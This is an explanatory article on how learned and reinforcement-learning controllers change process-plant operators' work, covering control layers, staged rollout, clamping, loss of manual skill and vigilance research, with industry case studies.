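# Operator vigilance, manual skill and readiness to take over when learned controllers run process plants

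## Background: plant control and the operator as fallback

Process plants make fuels, chemicals and clean water by running material through heated, cooled and pressurised equipment, often for months without stopping. Automatic controllers do most of the minute-to-minute adjusting. A board operator, the person who runs a process unit from the control-room console, supervises them, while field operators work outside among the equipment. In the 2020s some plants began to add learned controllers, which use a policy or model trained on data or in simulation. Many are trained by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error against a score. These controllers can make decisions that board operators used to make. The operator then supervises the learned controller and has to run the unit when it goes offline.

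### A distillation column and its base layer

A distillation column separates liquids that boil at different temperatures. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulates one that separates acetone from isopropanol. It is a convenient example because its control loops follow conventional practice. The mixture enters partway up a stack of ten trays. Steam boils the liquid in a reboiler at the bottom, and the vapour grows richer in acetone as it rises. A water-cooled condenser at the top turns the vapour back into liquid, which collects in a drum. A little over half of that liquid returns to the column as reflux, which sharpens the separation. The rest leaves as product, at about four tonnes an hour.

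Sensors and valves form the lowest tier of control. The base layer above them consists of simple feedback loops that hold individual flows, levels, temperatures and pressures at target values called setpoints. *Understand Advanced Process Control* (2016), a primer from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), divides each loop into three parts: a measurement, a controller that compares it with the setpoint, and an actuator, usually a valve. Five loops control the example column.

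| What the loop holds | What it adjusts | Permitted setpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Top-tray temperature | Reflux flow | 325–340 K |
| Bottom temperature | Steam to the reboiler | 345–365 K |
| Column pressure | Cooling water to the condenser | 0.90–1.12 bar |
| Liquid in the reflux drum | Product leaving the top | 16–40 kmol |
| Liquid in the reboiler | Product leaving the bottom | 18–46 kmol |

Once a minute, each loop computes an error *e*, the setpoint minus the measurement, and outputs *u = b + Ke + I*. *b* is the normal output, *K* is the gain, which sets how strongly the loop reacts, and *I* accumulates past errors, so a small but persistent error still moves the valve. For the top tray, *K* is negative, so the loop increases reflux when the tray is too hot. Most industrial loops use this rule or the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which adds a third term for the error's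 rate of change.

The base layer can handle many disturbances on its own. When Vyas and Mercangöz raised the cooling water temperature by 3 K, the pressure loop opened its valve from about 60% to 69%, and the pressure deviated by no more than 0.011 bar.

### The layers above and the safety system beside them

Each loop controls one variable, but the column's variables affect one another. Extra reflux makes the top product purer but also sends more cool liquid down the column. The bottom loop then adds steam, which sends more vapour to the condenser, and the pressure loop has to adjust in turn. A person or another system therefore has to choose setpoints that are compatible with one another.

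Advanced process control (APC) is software above the base layer that coordinates control loops by moving many setpoints together. Its usual form is model predictive control (MPC), which uses a model of the process to predict its response and choose the next moves within limits. It makes the first of those moves, takes fresh measurements and repeats the calculation. Where a plant has no such software, the board operator does the coordinating. The International Society of Automation (ISA) describes a standalone flow loop as getting its setpoint from the operator or an APC controller, and NTNU's lecture slides *Supervisory control* put the operator and MPC on the same tier. According to the slides, MPC has spread much less than people expected around 1990, especially outside refining and petrochemicals, and manual control is still common. So in many plants, a person currently does the job that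 a learned controller would do.

The safety system is separate and has fixed logic. Its only job is to force the unit into a safe condition, or "trip" it, when a measurement crosses a hard limit. The example column normally runs at 1.0 bar. At 1.35 bar the safety logic cuts off feed and steam, opens the cooling water fully and stops the plant. The trip stays latched until the pressure has fallen below 1.28 bar and someone resets it. Vyas and Mercangöz chose these figures for the simulation and do not recommend them for real plants. Alarms sound before the trip to leave time for a response, but they do not correct the problem themselves.

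The operator has to fill that gap. If the pump that returns reflux fails, the base layer cannot restore the flow, and the safety system will eventually trip the unit. Neither will start the spare pump. Vyas and Mercangöz ran 20 fault scenarios with nobody intervening, and 18 ended in a plant stop. This shows how little the two automatic layers do about an upset, an abnormal situation in which the process leaves its normal range and needs intervention. It doesn't estimate how often real plants stop, because the faults were chosen to call for intervention. For four scenarios with failed condenser cooling, the researchers found no single supervisory action that would have saved the run, so even a good operator would not have rescued every case.

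Vyas and Mercangöz tested whether software could also fill this role by replacing the operator with language-model agents and adding a step to check their proposed actions. With three of the four models, the number of stops fell to between five and eight. However, the simulated plant was paused while each model worked out its answer, whereas a real column would keep running.

### Where a learned controller fits

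In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that maps the state of the process (its temperatures, levels and compositions) to a control move. Training searches for the policy with the lowest expected total penalty over time, where the penalty might combine energy use with distance from the product specification. MPC uses an explicit model to solve a new optimisation at every step, whereas a trained policy returns a move directly because most of the computation was done during training.

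*A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes several levels of the hierarchy at which such a policy can be used. In the base layer, researchers mostly use the policy to tune PID loops or build the PID structure into it, and they seldom replace the PID loop. Higher up, the policy chooses setpoints as prices and plant conditions change. It can also sit above MPC, setting a schedule while the MPC keeps the process within its constraints. Bloor and colleagues favour such hybrids partly because standard reinforcement learning does not by itself guarantee that a loop will be stable or settle exactly on its setpoint.

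The layer at which a learned policy acts determines what automatic control the operator still has when the policy stops. A policy above model predictive control (MPC) leaves the MPC running, and one that chooses setpoints leaves the base-layer controllers running. If the policy moves valves directly, there may be no automatic control left, and the operator would have to control the valves by hand.

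The best-known industrial case is close to that last arrangement. Yokogawa (2023), a Japanese control-system supplier, announced that ENEOS Materials had adopted its reinforcement-learning controller for direct control of a distillation column, and called this a world first. In Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a company manager explains that the plant's engineers did not want to displace PID or APC where those worked, and looked for a process that still needed frequent operator action. According to the company announcement that Electronics Era reprinted, experienced staff had previously worked the valves on their own judgement, so the learned controller replaced manual work that they did daily.

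The safety system normally stays the same when a learned controller is added. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* reports that engineers at the Saudi plant connected learned agents to the existing control system and left its safety and interlock functions intact.

### Shadow mode, advisory mode, closed-loop authority

Plants can give a learned controller authority in stages. In shadow mode, the controller computes moves that the system records but does not carry out. On the example column, it might log that it would lower the top-tray setpoint by half a degree. The operator runs the column as usual, and engineers later compare the controller's moves with the operator's. In advisory mode, the controller recommends moves and the operator decides whether to make them. At the chemical company Evonik, operators review a model's recommendations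 before adjusting a column that separates 1-butene, according to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*.

Closed-loop authority is the controller's power to make moves without approval, within set limits such as the permitted setpoints in the table above. These limits restrict what the controller may request, but Vyas and Mercangöz caution that they do not guarantee a safe path for the process afterwards. For example, two setpoints can each be within range but be a bad combination for that day's feed. The safety system can override the controller's requests, and the equipment's condition determines whether they can be carried out, since no command can open a seized valve.

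Shedding a learned controller means removing it from control of the plant, either automatically or by the operator's choice. Automatic shedding requires a way to detect that the controller has stopped working, such as the commonly used watchdog timer, which runs out unless fresh values keep arriving. Engineers have traditionally had to design watchdog timers and shed logic for each APC project, judging by *Unique Applications for Embedded Model Predictive Control Technology* (Beall, 2019), a set of vendor slides that advertises a newer product as needing neither.

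Yokogawa's *FVX110 User Manual* describes this fallback for a single loop that takes its setpoint from a computer. If the computer fails to renew the setpoint within a preset time, the loop marks the signal as bad and drops to a lower mode. Engineers choose in advance whether the loop then follows another loop's output, holds its own setpoint in automatic, or goes to manual. They also choose whether it returns to the computer's setpoint by itself once the signal recovers. An operator who doesn't know these settings may not know who or what will be controlling the loop after the signal fails or recovers.

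### Three things that "manual" can mean

For learned controllers, the relevant sense of manual operation is running the unit with the learned controller off. Plant staff use "manual" for at least three states, which require very different work from the operator.

In setpoint operation, the base-layer loops stay in automatic and the operator chooses their setpoints. On the column, the operator enters 331 K for the top tray and the loop adjusts the reflux flow to reach it. The operator cannot change a loop's output directly in this mode, as ManualsLib's *Single Loop Operation in Automatic Mode* states for one commercial controller. The hard part is knowing which setpoints suit the current feed and waiting long enough to see the effect of the last change.

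In valve operation, some loops are in manual and the operator sets their outputs. The changeover can be smooth because the manual output starts at the last automatic value, as in ManualsLib's *Section 8 Operation Examples*. After that, only the operator corrects the temperature. Operators switch loops to manual to get through large disturbances, change setpoints or quiet an oscillating loop. AIChE's *Troubleshooting Process Control Problems* gives the switching of heaters and dryers in ethylene plants as a common occasion for this. Many loops may also run in manual routinely. A conference abstract, AIChE's *AI Enables Industrial Autonomous Operations*, cites expert estimates that up to 30% of loops do, though it promotes a product meant to fix this problem.

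In field operation, a field operator works the equipment by hand, turning a handwheel or opening a bypass beside the column, while the board operator watches the effect on a screen and talks over the radio. Operators resort to this when a valve or its signal has failed, and the two must coordinate while seeing different things.

Shedding a learned controller usually puts the operator in setpoint operation. If the controller writes setpoints, the loops below it can go on holding temperature, pressure and level without it. This is because of how engineers stack the layers, though they can configure a particular plant differently. With Rockwell Automation's *PPID shed settings*, for instance, engineers can choose whether a loop keeps its last output, takes a preset one or changes mode when an interlock trips. The main exception is a controller that writes valve positions. Shedding it puts the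 operator straight into valve operation unless the designers kept a working loop underneath.

Less obviously, operators can also end up controlling valves directly because many loops switch to manual on their own when their measurement looks bad. This is a sensible precaution against a broken sensor. Control Global's *A complex DCS quandary* (2024) describes a fired heater whose temperature reading went above the top of its range during a busy start-up. The loop switched to manual, as it was configured to do by default, and held its last output, which supplied enough fuel to keep the temperature climbing. Nobody noticed the change of mode, and the heater nearly burnt. No learned controller was involved, but a learned controller generally reads the same instruments as the loops beneath it, so one bad sensor could disable both the controller and a loop at once. An operator who expected to adjust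 setpoints would then find one valve frozen among loops that still looked normal.

### Bainbridge's irony

The worry that automation undermines its own human backup is more than forty years old, and people still cite the version in *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Bainbridge (1983). She argued that designers tend to see the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. This leaves the operator with the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection for which designers may have provided little support. The operator's two main duties are to monitor the automatic system and to take over, or call someone more experienced, when it goes wrong. Both depend on abilities that people acquire and keep by controlling the process, which the automatic system now does instead. The remaining job is therefore, in her words, "only possible for someone who is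 in on-line control".

Her argument has four parts, which concern monitoring for rare failures, the operator's current knowledge of the plant (which she called "working storage"), long-term knowledge of how the process behaves, and manual skill.

She allowed for two exceptions. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant can do it automatically and nobody needs to take over, and if alarms come all day, operators get plenty of practice from ordinary work. The problem is worst where a shutdown is costly and the automation is good. Her last irony was therefore that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

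Bainbridge reasoned from earlier studies rather than an experiment of her own. She had mostly process plants in mind, with some examples from the flight deck, and wrote long before anyone put a learned controller on a column. Her clearest cases concern operators who no longer moved the valves. Operators have already lost much of that practice wherever the base layer stays in automatic. A learned controller with closed-loop authority also chooses the setpoints, so they lose practice at that too. On the example column, an operator who is out of practice with the valves may manage well enough after a shed, because the loops still hold the temperatures. But the operator must now decide which temperatures to set for the current feed and cooling water, a decision the controller had been making.

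## How the operator's work changes at each rollout stage

On the example column, the job of choosing temperature setpoints passes from the operator to the learned controller in stages, because it is made up of several smaller jobs. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports a laboratory experiment with thirty people on a simulated control task, and it separates four of these jobs: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Without software above the base layer, the operator does all four. Kern (2015), in *Multivariable Control Performance*, points out that operating teams worked this way long before computers.

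### Four stages on the example column

Suppose a plant introduces a learned controller on the column in four stages. The controller starts in shadow mode, then moves to advisory mode. In the third stage it has closed-loop authority over the top-tray setpoint, but only between 330 and 332 K. In the fourth it has closed-loop authority over all five setpoints across their full permitted ranges.

| Stage | What the operator watches | What the operator decides | What the operator does | Practice left in choosing and timing moves |
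|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | The process, as before | Every setpoint change, its size and its timing | Enters the changes | All of it |
| Advisory mode | The process and the recommended move | Whether to accept, alter or refuse the recommendation | Enters or approves the value | Devising a move only after refusing one or when none is offered; some timing |
| Closed loop, narrow limits | The process, the controller's moves and the distance to each limit | Where the limits should sit | Shifts limits; runs whatever the controller does not cover | Coarse moves and the setpoints outside the controller; no fine adjustment |
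| Closed loop, wide authority | Overall performance, alarms and the controller's status | What the unit should achieve and whether to leave the controller on | Changes a limit occasionally; sheds the controller in trouble | Very little in normal running; mainly start-ups, upsets and periods with the controller off |

The entries in the last column are inferences from the tasks, not measurements, and they do not show how well an operator would take over at each stage. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that schemes that rank automation by level predict much about performance in complex work.

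Operators keep their manual practice during shadow mode, which can also be a good time to write down what they know. In *Switching off*, Boder, a consultant with 39 years in industrial technology, advises engineers designing an APC application to sit down with several shift operators and go through how they run the unit in manual. He wants the engineers to learn which variables the operators move, which constraints they watch and how they relieve those constraints. Boder recommends this for the controller's design, but notes from these conversations would also record how the crew ran the unit before they stopped doing it every day.

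When the controller is held to narrow limits, it first takes over the operator's frequent small corrections. If the feed changes and the top tray needs to be at 334 K, the operator still has to recognise that and move the range. Once the controller has the full range, it makes this change too. The operator's work is then close to what Bainbridge described for some process plants, where normal operation is automated and people handle start-up and abnormal conditions.

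### Judging a move and devising one

Operators start to get less practice in advisory mode, even though they still have the final say. Suppose the acetone leaving the top of the column drifts off specification on a warm afternoon. An operator working without advice has to notice the drift, decide whether to change the top or bottom temperature, choose a change of half a degree rather than two, and wait to see the result before changing anything else. In advisory mode, the screen shows a suggestion to lower the top tray temperature from 331 to 330.5 K. The operator checks that the value is within range, that the direction makes sense and that nothing happening outside makes this a bad time for the change.

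An operator could make all of those checks correctly without being able to explain why half a degree was the right amount. The operator also learns less from the outcome, because people who choose a move themselves can compare the trend an hour later with what they expected, while those who accept a recommendation mostly find out whether the software was right.

Proper checking is hard work, however. Kluge, Nazir and Manca (2014), in *Advanced Applications in Process Control and Training Needs of Field and Control Room Operators*, argue that validating an optimiser's proposal means tracing causes and effects through the plant and mentally simulating the results of changes. Operators who did this for each recommendation would exercise much of the knowledge they need for manual operation, but advisory mode lets them accept a recommendation without checking it.

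Kluge and colleagues also write that plants seldom let MPC and real-time optimisation act fully automatically, and that control-room operators check and implement the results. Real-time optimisation is software that periodically recalculates the most profitable operating conditions. Their account is hard to reconcile with Boder's, in which MPC adjusts the process every minute by itself. Practice evidently varies between plants, so we can't tell from a plant's use of MPC which of these jobs its operators have.

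Evonik Oxeno, Evonik's business in chemicals with four carbon atoms, was still at the advisory stage in November 2026. Chemical Processing reports that it had models in live use at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. The models draw on more than a million precomputed simulations, so they can recommend operating conditions within seconds. The company's researchers associate a dashboard for the 1-butene column, introduced in late 2024, with an average 6% fall in daily steam use. If the dashboard caused that saving, operators must have run the column differently than they would have without it, so some decisions had already shifted to the model. Evonik is also developing a way to transfer the results to the control system automatically, which would remove the operator's remaining step.

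ENEOS Materials used an advisory stage before moving to closed-loop control. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that in the second of three commissioning steps, the learned controller generated the valve settings and the plant's operators typed them into the control system.

### Supervising a controller that makes its own moves

Once the controller can act without approval, the operator supervises it. The best descriptions of this work come from model predictive control (MPC), which refineries have used in closed loop for decades. They should apply fairly well to setting limits and deciding whether to switch the controller off. They may understate how hard it is to predict what a learned controller will do next, because MPC calculates a forecast that a display can show, and a trained policy may not calculate one.

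Boder reports that most plants give operators considerable freedom. Operators can change the high and low limits on the variables that the MPC moves and on those it tries to keep in bounds. They can also "drop" a non-critical variable from the calculation or switch the whole application off. When an operator drops a variable, the MPC solves the problem again with what is left and may start moving something else.

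To use these powers well, operators need to know what the controller is set up to achieve. In *The MPC elucidator*, Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) carried out a cognitive task analysis, a structured study of what people must know and decide in a job. They found that the displays of the time, which spread tables of numbers over several pages, gave operators poor support for monitoring, diagnosing and controlling MPC. They designed a graphical replacement.

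Teaching slides on this case, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Nuclear and Process Control Plants*, reproduce one of the old pages, which covers a single temperature in a refinery unit. The measured value is 579.3, the calculated steady-state value is 581.36, and the limits are 400 and 600. These four numbers appear among tuning weights, status flags and ramp rates. To work out where the controller is taking the unit, the operator has to compare the present value, the expected value and the limits, then do the same for the other variables. According to the slides, a typical controller has 20 to 30 variables to keep within bounds and six to eight to move. Operators also have to distinguish the limits they set themselves from the hard limits engineers set, and identify which variables the controller is pushing up or down for economic reasons.

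*Data Visualization for Large-Scale Model Predictive Control* (Elnawawi, 2020) describes a much larger controller, with 44 inputs and 64 outputs, at the Parkland refinery in Burnaby, Canada. It runs a fluid catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as gasoline. A matrix of gains shows how far each output eventually moves per unit change in each input.

A small part of that matrix shows why the controller's moves can look strange. In figures that Elnawawi rescaled to protect the refinery's data, raising one input by one unit raises a particular output by about 0.126, while raising another input by one unit changes the same output by only 0.0021. To cancel a one-unit rise in the first input using the second, the controller would have to lower the second by 60 units, which would disturb another output. An operator who sees the second input drop sharply cannot quickly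 connect the drop with a small change elsewhere.

Kluge and colleagues, citing Jamieson and Guerlain, write that process operators must manage their automation more often and in more complex ways than pilots manage a flight management system. This is a reason for caution when applying findings about pilots to control rooms.

Operators may also need to know what a controller assumes. Krebsbach and Musliner (2003) visited more than five refineries and recorded over a week of operations. *Plant + Control System + Human* describes a cracker that lost half its combustion air when a blower malfunctioned. The temperature fell, and a base-layer loop responded by admitting more hot catalyst. That is the right response when the air supply is normal, but with half the air it lowered the temperature further. The plant's official procedure told the operator to enter an abnormally low temperature setpoint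 so that the loop would leave the catalyst flow unchanged. The operator therefore had to anticipate the loop's mistake as well as follow the plant's behaviour. A learned controller could make the same kind of mistake if its training had not included a failed blower.

When the controller's behaviour stops making sense, operators tend to switch it off. Drawing on earlier work, Ranjan and Kaisare report in *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control (MPC)* that operators commonly do so because the MPC made a move that they would not have made or could not understand. They add that few studies have tried to quantify these difficulties. Boder lists other causes, such as an important constraint missing from the design, a model that has drifted away from the process, or a shift that missed the training. He also finds that operators often switch off a large controller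 entirely when they could have isolated the faulty part. Krebsbach and Musliner describe APC as all-or-nothing, with the operator taking no part in the functions it controls while it is on and taking charge of everything once it is off.

Some operators switch APC off because they like running the unit themselves. Boder treats this as a problem to correct by showing them the controller's benefits. However, these operators are getting manual practice that their colleagues are not.

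A successful MPC project leaves operators little time to practice manual control. Lecture slides from Statoil, the Norwegian oil company, set out a rollout that starts with tuning the base layer and preparing the operators. Engineers then make deliberate test moves to build the models, activate the MPC step by step under different combinations of constraints, and train the operators again. In normal operation after the rollout, the MPC is in service at least 99% of the time. Over a year of continuous running, that leaves at most 88 hours with the MPC off, shared among all the shift crews. Some of those hours will be during upsets, when it is hard to relearn manual skills. Richard McCormick of the systems integrator Mick Automation told Hebert (2012), in *Under the Hood with MPC*, that operators quickly lose their feeling for how far to move variables once MPC is out of service, though this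 is one practitioner's observation.

### How clamping takes authority back

A controller can be on while the operator makes most of the decisions. This happens when operators "clamp" a variable by bringing its high and low limits close together.

The controller may choose any setpoint within the operator's lower and upper limits. For the top tray of the example column, the full range is 325 to 340 K, which gives the controller 15 K of room. If the operator enters limits of 330.5 and 331.5 K, it has 1 K. If both limits are 331 K, it has none, and the operator must move the limits to reach 332 K. The operator is then back in setpoint operation, although the screen still shows the controller as on.

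Boder calls this the most common problem he has seen with multivariable controllers. At one refinery, engineers had installed an optimiser above the controllers for a catalytic cracker and several distillation units, but it had been switched off for quite a while. Boder found that the operators had gradually clamped most of the flows, temperatures and pressures that the controllers could move, along with many of the constraints, so the optimiser had almost nothing left to adjust.

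Operators often have a good reason to clamp a variable at first. In Elnawawi's summary of work by Guerlain and colleagues, the reason is a faulty instrument or a local condition in the plant. Conditions may take days or weeks to return to normal, and by then people may have forgotten to restore the limits. Each clamped variable removes one degree of freedom, so the controller has to meet its targets by moving something else, such as the unit's feed rate. To an operator who doesn't know about the clamp, the controller seems to be working badly, which looks like a reason to switch it off.

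Finding the cause can take a long time. Elnawawi's procedure starts from the variable that has gone wrong and checks every input that affects it for a clamp. If there is none, the search moves to the other outputs those inputs affect, then to the inputs that affect those outputs, and so on through the matrix. Staff at the Parkland refinery told him that wrong clamps and instrument faults were everyday problems, and they were much more frequent there than mismatches between the model and the plant.

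An operator who sets a clamp is choosing setpoints again and so keeps some skill, but the operator on the next shift may inherit a half-disabled controller without realising it. Clamps can also mislead managers who are deciding whether to widen a learned controller's authority. If operators clamped most of the setpoints during a recorded 1,000 hours in closed loop, they did much of the controlling during those hours. The record would need to show how far the controller was free to move the setpoints as well as how long it was on.

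A learned controller may also respond to clamps differently from MPC. MPC includes the new limits in its next calculation and adjusts the variables that are still free to compensate. A trained policy that does not receive the limits as an input would keep outputting the same move, and the control system would keep stopping it at the limit. The policy's training would determine whether it adjusted the other setpoints to compensate.

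Plants can prevent clamping by locking the limits, so that operators can only switch the controller on or off and change a few essential values. Boder says that few sites do this. Locking the limits forces engineers to fix problems that operators can no longer work around, but it may stop good operators from acting on their own judgment about which constraints matter. It also removes the partial settings in which an operator shares the work with the controller, so the operator must either supervise the controller or run everything.

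### What companies have published about their operators

Published accounts of learned controllers in plants come mostly from the companies that built or bought them, and cover energy and stability in far more detail than operators' work. The best-documented case is ENEOS Materials' project with Yokogawa, which began in August 2020. The controller learned on a simulator before the advisory step, then ran the column in closed loop for 35 days in January and February 2022. After a maintenance shutdown, it ran for most of another year before ENEOS Materials formally adopted it. Yokogawa claims that the controller eliminated manual inputs, lightened the workload, reduced mental stress and used 40% less steam than manual control.

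According to interviews in Yokogawa's case study, several operators telephoned a member of the production team during the 35-day run to ask whether they could stop the controller, because it was doing things with the valves that they had not thought of. They evidently could stop it but were unsure whether they should. The staff say that operators are now comfortable with the controller and that people can learn new techniques by watching it. This is a reason not to assume that supervision only erodes knowledge, though operators who have watched a technique may not be able to carry it out.

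Staff also told Yokogawa that they weren't worried about safety, partly because they could stop the controller and return to normal operation through the plant's control system. But on this column, normal operation meant working the two valves by hand, so the fallback depends on a skill that operators no longer use every day. When the team tries a new version of the controller, it can also go back to the current one, but this wouldn't help if both versions lacked a working sensor.

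ENEOS Corporation has a separate project with the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks at its Kawasaki refinery. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System* (2023) describes a two-day trial, announced in December 2021, followed by repeated tests and continuous operation from January 2023. The system runs a unit that extracts butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, and adjusts nine valves at once to control 13 factors. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024) covers a crude oil distillation unit, where continuous operation began in January 2024 with 13 valves, 24 factors and 930 sensors.

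On the crude unit, the system also handles switches between crude oils, which disturb the whole unit and would otherwise give operators regular practice with large adjustments. The companies claim better stability and efficiency than manual operation on both units. They say they want to depend less on technicians' varying skill. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes the aim as operation "independent of human skills" while the number of experienced operators falls. None of these announcements explains what operators now do during a shift or what happens when the system stops.

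At Aramco's Fadhili plant, learned controllers run the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. Yokogawa (2025) says it introduced them in three phases, extending them section by section until they controlled the core of the process. It reports that the unit used 10% to 15% less steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs the acid gases, and that there was a "significant decrease in operator manual intervention". These were initial results, and a detailed evaluation was still under way. Engineer Live's *AI agency* repeats the decrease in interventions without giving a number. Neither account explains whether operators intervened less because the process needed it less or because they left more to the controllers.

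The project at Borouge, a petrochemicals company in Abu Dhabi, aims at a different part of the job, with software meant to detect and resolve abnormal situations on the operator's behalf. Honeywell (2025) announced a proof of concept for an AI-driven control room there, and Honeywell (2026) introduced the resulting product, Experion Cognition, after a live demonstration. Honeywell says that the software makes recommendations and automated decisions, and that in several pilots it made predictions an average of five to ten minutes before alarm incidents. When controllers have wide closed-loop authority, small upsets are among the few chances operators still have to practice, and a system that worked as advertised would remove many of them. Honeywell doesn't say which actions the software took by itself at Borouge, and Borouge still has to decide how far to extend it.

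None of the accounts of these five deployments reports a test of operators' manual performance before or after the controller took over. The companies may have run such tests without publishing them. The comparisons with manual operation measure steam, stability or product quality under the old arrangement, so they don't show whether today's operators could still match those results.

### More units for each operator

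When operators intervene less often, a plant also appears to need fewer of them. Suppose one unit requires six interventions an hour and each takes five minutes, so the operator spends half of every hour on them. If a learned controller cuts the number to two, interventions take ten minutes an hour, and one operator could look after three such units while still spending half of every hour on interventions. In general, the time spent on interventions is *Nrt*, where *N* is the number of units, *r* the rate of interventions on each and *t* the time each one takes. When *r* falls, a manager can raise *N* without making the average hour any busier.

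Suppliers present this as a benefit. Honeywell says its software can help by "ultimately increasing the operator's scope of responsibilities", and links this to the retirement of long-serving operators and a shortage of skilled staff. It also claims less experienced operators could run plants with a veteran's knowledge. It gives no number of units per operator, and "scope" could mean more duties as well as more units. McCormick made a related case for MPC in his interview with Hebert, listing too many units to control at once among the human limitations that MPC minimises. None of the five deployments has a published change in the number of units per operator, so for learned controllers this is still a prospect that suppliers advertise.

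The calculation works for average workload, but an operator also has to cope with the worst hour. Neighbouring units often share steam, cooling water and electricity, and their learned controllers may share software or a network connection. One failure could then take all three controllers out of service within minutes. The operator would have to run three units by hand, although the staffing calculation assumed ten minutes of work an hour on each. Supervising three units also makes it harder to keep up manual practice, because an operator who takes one unit out of closed loop for an hour still has to supervise the other two.

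## Why a controller that seldom fails is hard to watch

An operator who supervises a learned controller has to notice when it goes wrong. Alarms catch the obvious failures, such as a pressure above its limit or a controller that has stopped sending values. Bainbridge thought alarms were necessary for this because people cannot keep watching for unlikely faults. But alarms can miss a controller that makes poor decisions within its limits. Suppose the controller on the example column misjudges a new feed and holds the top tray at 334 K when it should be at 331 K. Both values are within the permitted range, so no alarm sounds while the acetone loses purity. To catch the mistake early, the operator has to look at the screen and notice that 334 K looks wrong.

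Psychologists have studied this kind of watching since the 1940s, mostly with simpler displays and far more frequent signals than a plant provides.

### Mackworth's clock task

*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter, connects vigilance research to surveillance problems in the Second World War. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which observers watched a clock-like pointer move in steps and had to report an occasional double step. According to Klein and Feltmate's review, *The vigilance decrement* (2025), Mackworth found that people detected fewer signals as the watch went on, with a clear loss after the first half hour, and that the same happened with sounds. This decline in detecting rare signals is called the vigilance decrement.

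The vigilance decrement is usually partial. Klein and Feltmate reproduce results from three laboratories whose tasks had about 30 signals an hour. In one, detection fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to slightly above 50%, over 80 minutes in one and two hours in the other.

Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decrement. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Ten years later, Jenkins found that a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decrement. These results suggest that a shift supervisor will achieve little by telling a crew to concentrate harder, and that the phone calls operators complain about may help.

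### Worse at seeing, or slower to call it

An operator who reports fewer faults late in a watch may have become worse at telling a fault from normal variation. Alternatively, the operator may see as well as before but want more evidence before calling something a fault. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities with two proportions. Hits are the share of real signals that the observer reports, and false alarms are the share of harmless events that the observer reports as signals. Sensitivity *d′* and the response criterion *c* are then:

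*d′* = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

*c* = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A higher *d′* means better discrimination, and a higher *c* means more reluctance to report. The invented figures below show two ways an operator's hit rate could fall from 85% to 70%.

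| Operator's state | Hits | False alarms | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the watch | 85% | 5% | 2.68 | 0.30 |
| Late, with poorer discrimination | 70% | 13% | 1.65 | 0.30 |
| Late, with more reluctance | 70% | 1.6% | 2.67 | 0.81 |

Only false alarms, where an operator suspects a fault that isn't there, distinguish the two late states. Managers who count only missed faults can't tell which problem their plant has.

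Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether a stricter criterion or a loss of sensitivity causes the decrement. Klein and Feltmate report that Broadbent and Gregory found a stricter criterion that year, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. Parasuraman proposed a compromise in 1979. In the studies he reviewed, sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and the observer had to compare each one with a remembered standard. In his own experiments, the criterion became stricter in every condition. An operator trying to recall yesterday's valve position is also making a comparison from memory, but most process variables change slowly. Parasuraman's analysis therefore suggests that a stricter criterion is the more likely problem at a plant.

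See and colleagues disputed this in 1995. They pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found a loss of sensitivity in most of them, across many kinds of task. Thomson and colleagues replied in 2016 that many of these losses could be artefacts. When a task is so easy that false alarms are already near zero, a stricter criterion lowers the hits but cannot lower the false alarms much further, so the calculated *d′* falls.

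They tested the idea by asking people to pick out words for four-legged animals. Some lists included other animals as lures, which produced more false alarms. When the researchers compared only the targets with the lures, they found that the criterion had shifted but sensitivity had not fallen. Fraulini and colleagues criticised the researchers' theory and methods, and Klein and Feltmate consider it unwarranted to reject sensitivity loss in general.

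A third possibility is that the observer stops responding for a while. In 2021, McCarley and Yamani found evidence of lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses. Another group applied their method to a large dataset and found that the apparent loss of sensitivity was really lapses. For a control room, the stricter criterion is the best supported of the three.

### Depleted attention, underload and wandering minds

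One theory of why performance changes is that watching uses up mental resources faster than they recover. Helton and Russell (2015) explain that resource theorists mean specific resources for executive processing (directing and controlling thought), not a general store of willpower. The theory predicts that performance will fall more over time when the task also places demands on memory.

The opposing view is that monotonous work gives people too little to do, so they withdraw effort and respond mindlessly, or their thoughts drift. Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) tested this in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* by measuring workload and stress during two types of vigilance task. They concluded that performance declines because people's capacity for effortful attention is limited. Their evidence suggests that watching is not restful,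 though people can find a task tiring and still daydream during it.

The theories lead to different advice for a quiet shift. An operator whose attention is depleted needs a rest or a different kind of task, while an underloaded operator would benefit from more work. Klein and Feltmate expect no single explanation to be sufficient, because several causes can operate at once and in different proportions.

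The Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of operating companies and vendors, wanted to know how much work is too little for a board operator. Emerson (2021), a control-system supplier that donated technology to the project, described the plan. James Henry of Lamar University would have students run a simulated debutaniser, a distillation column common in refineries. The researchers would vary the workload from boredom to overload and introduce upsets along the way. Henry expected the students to respond best at a moderate workload and worse at both extremes.

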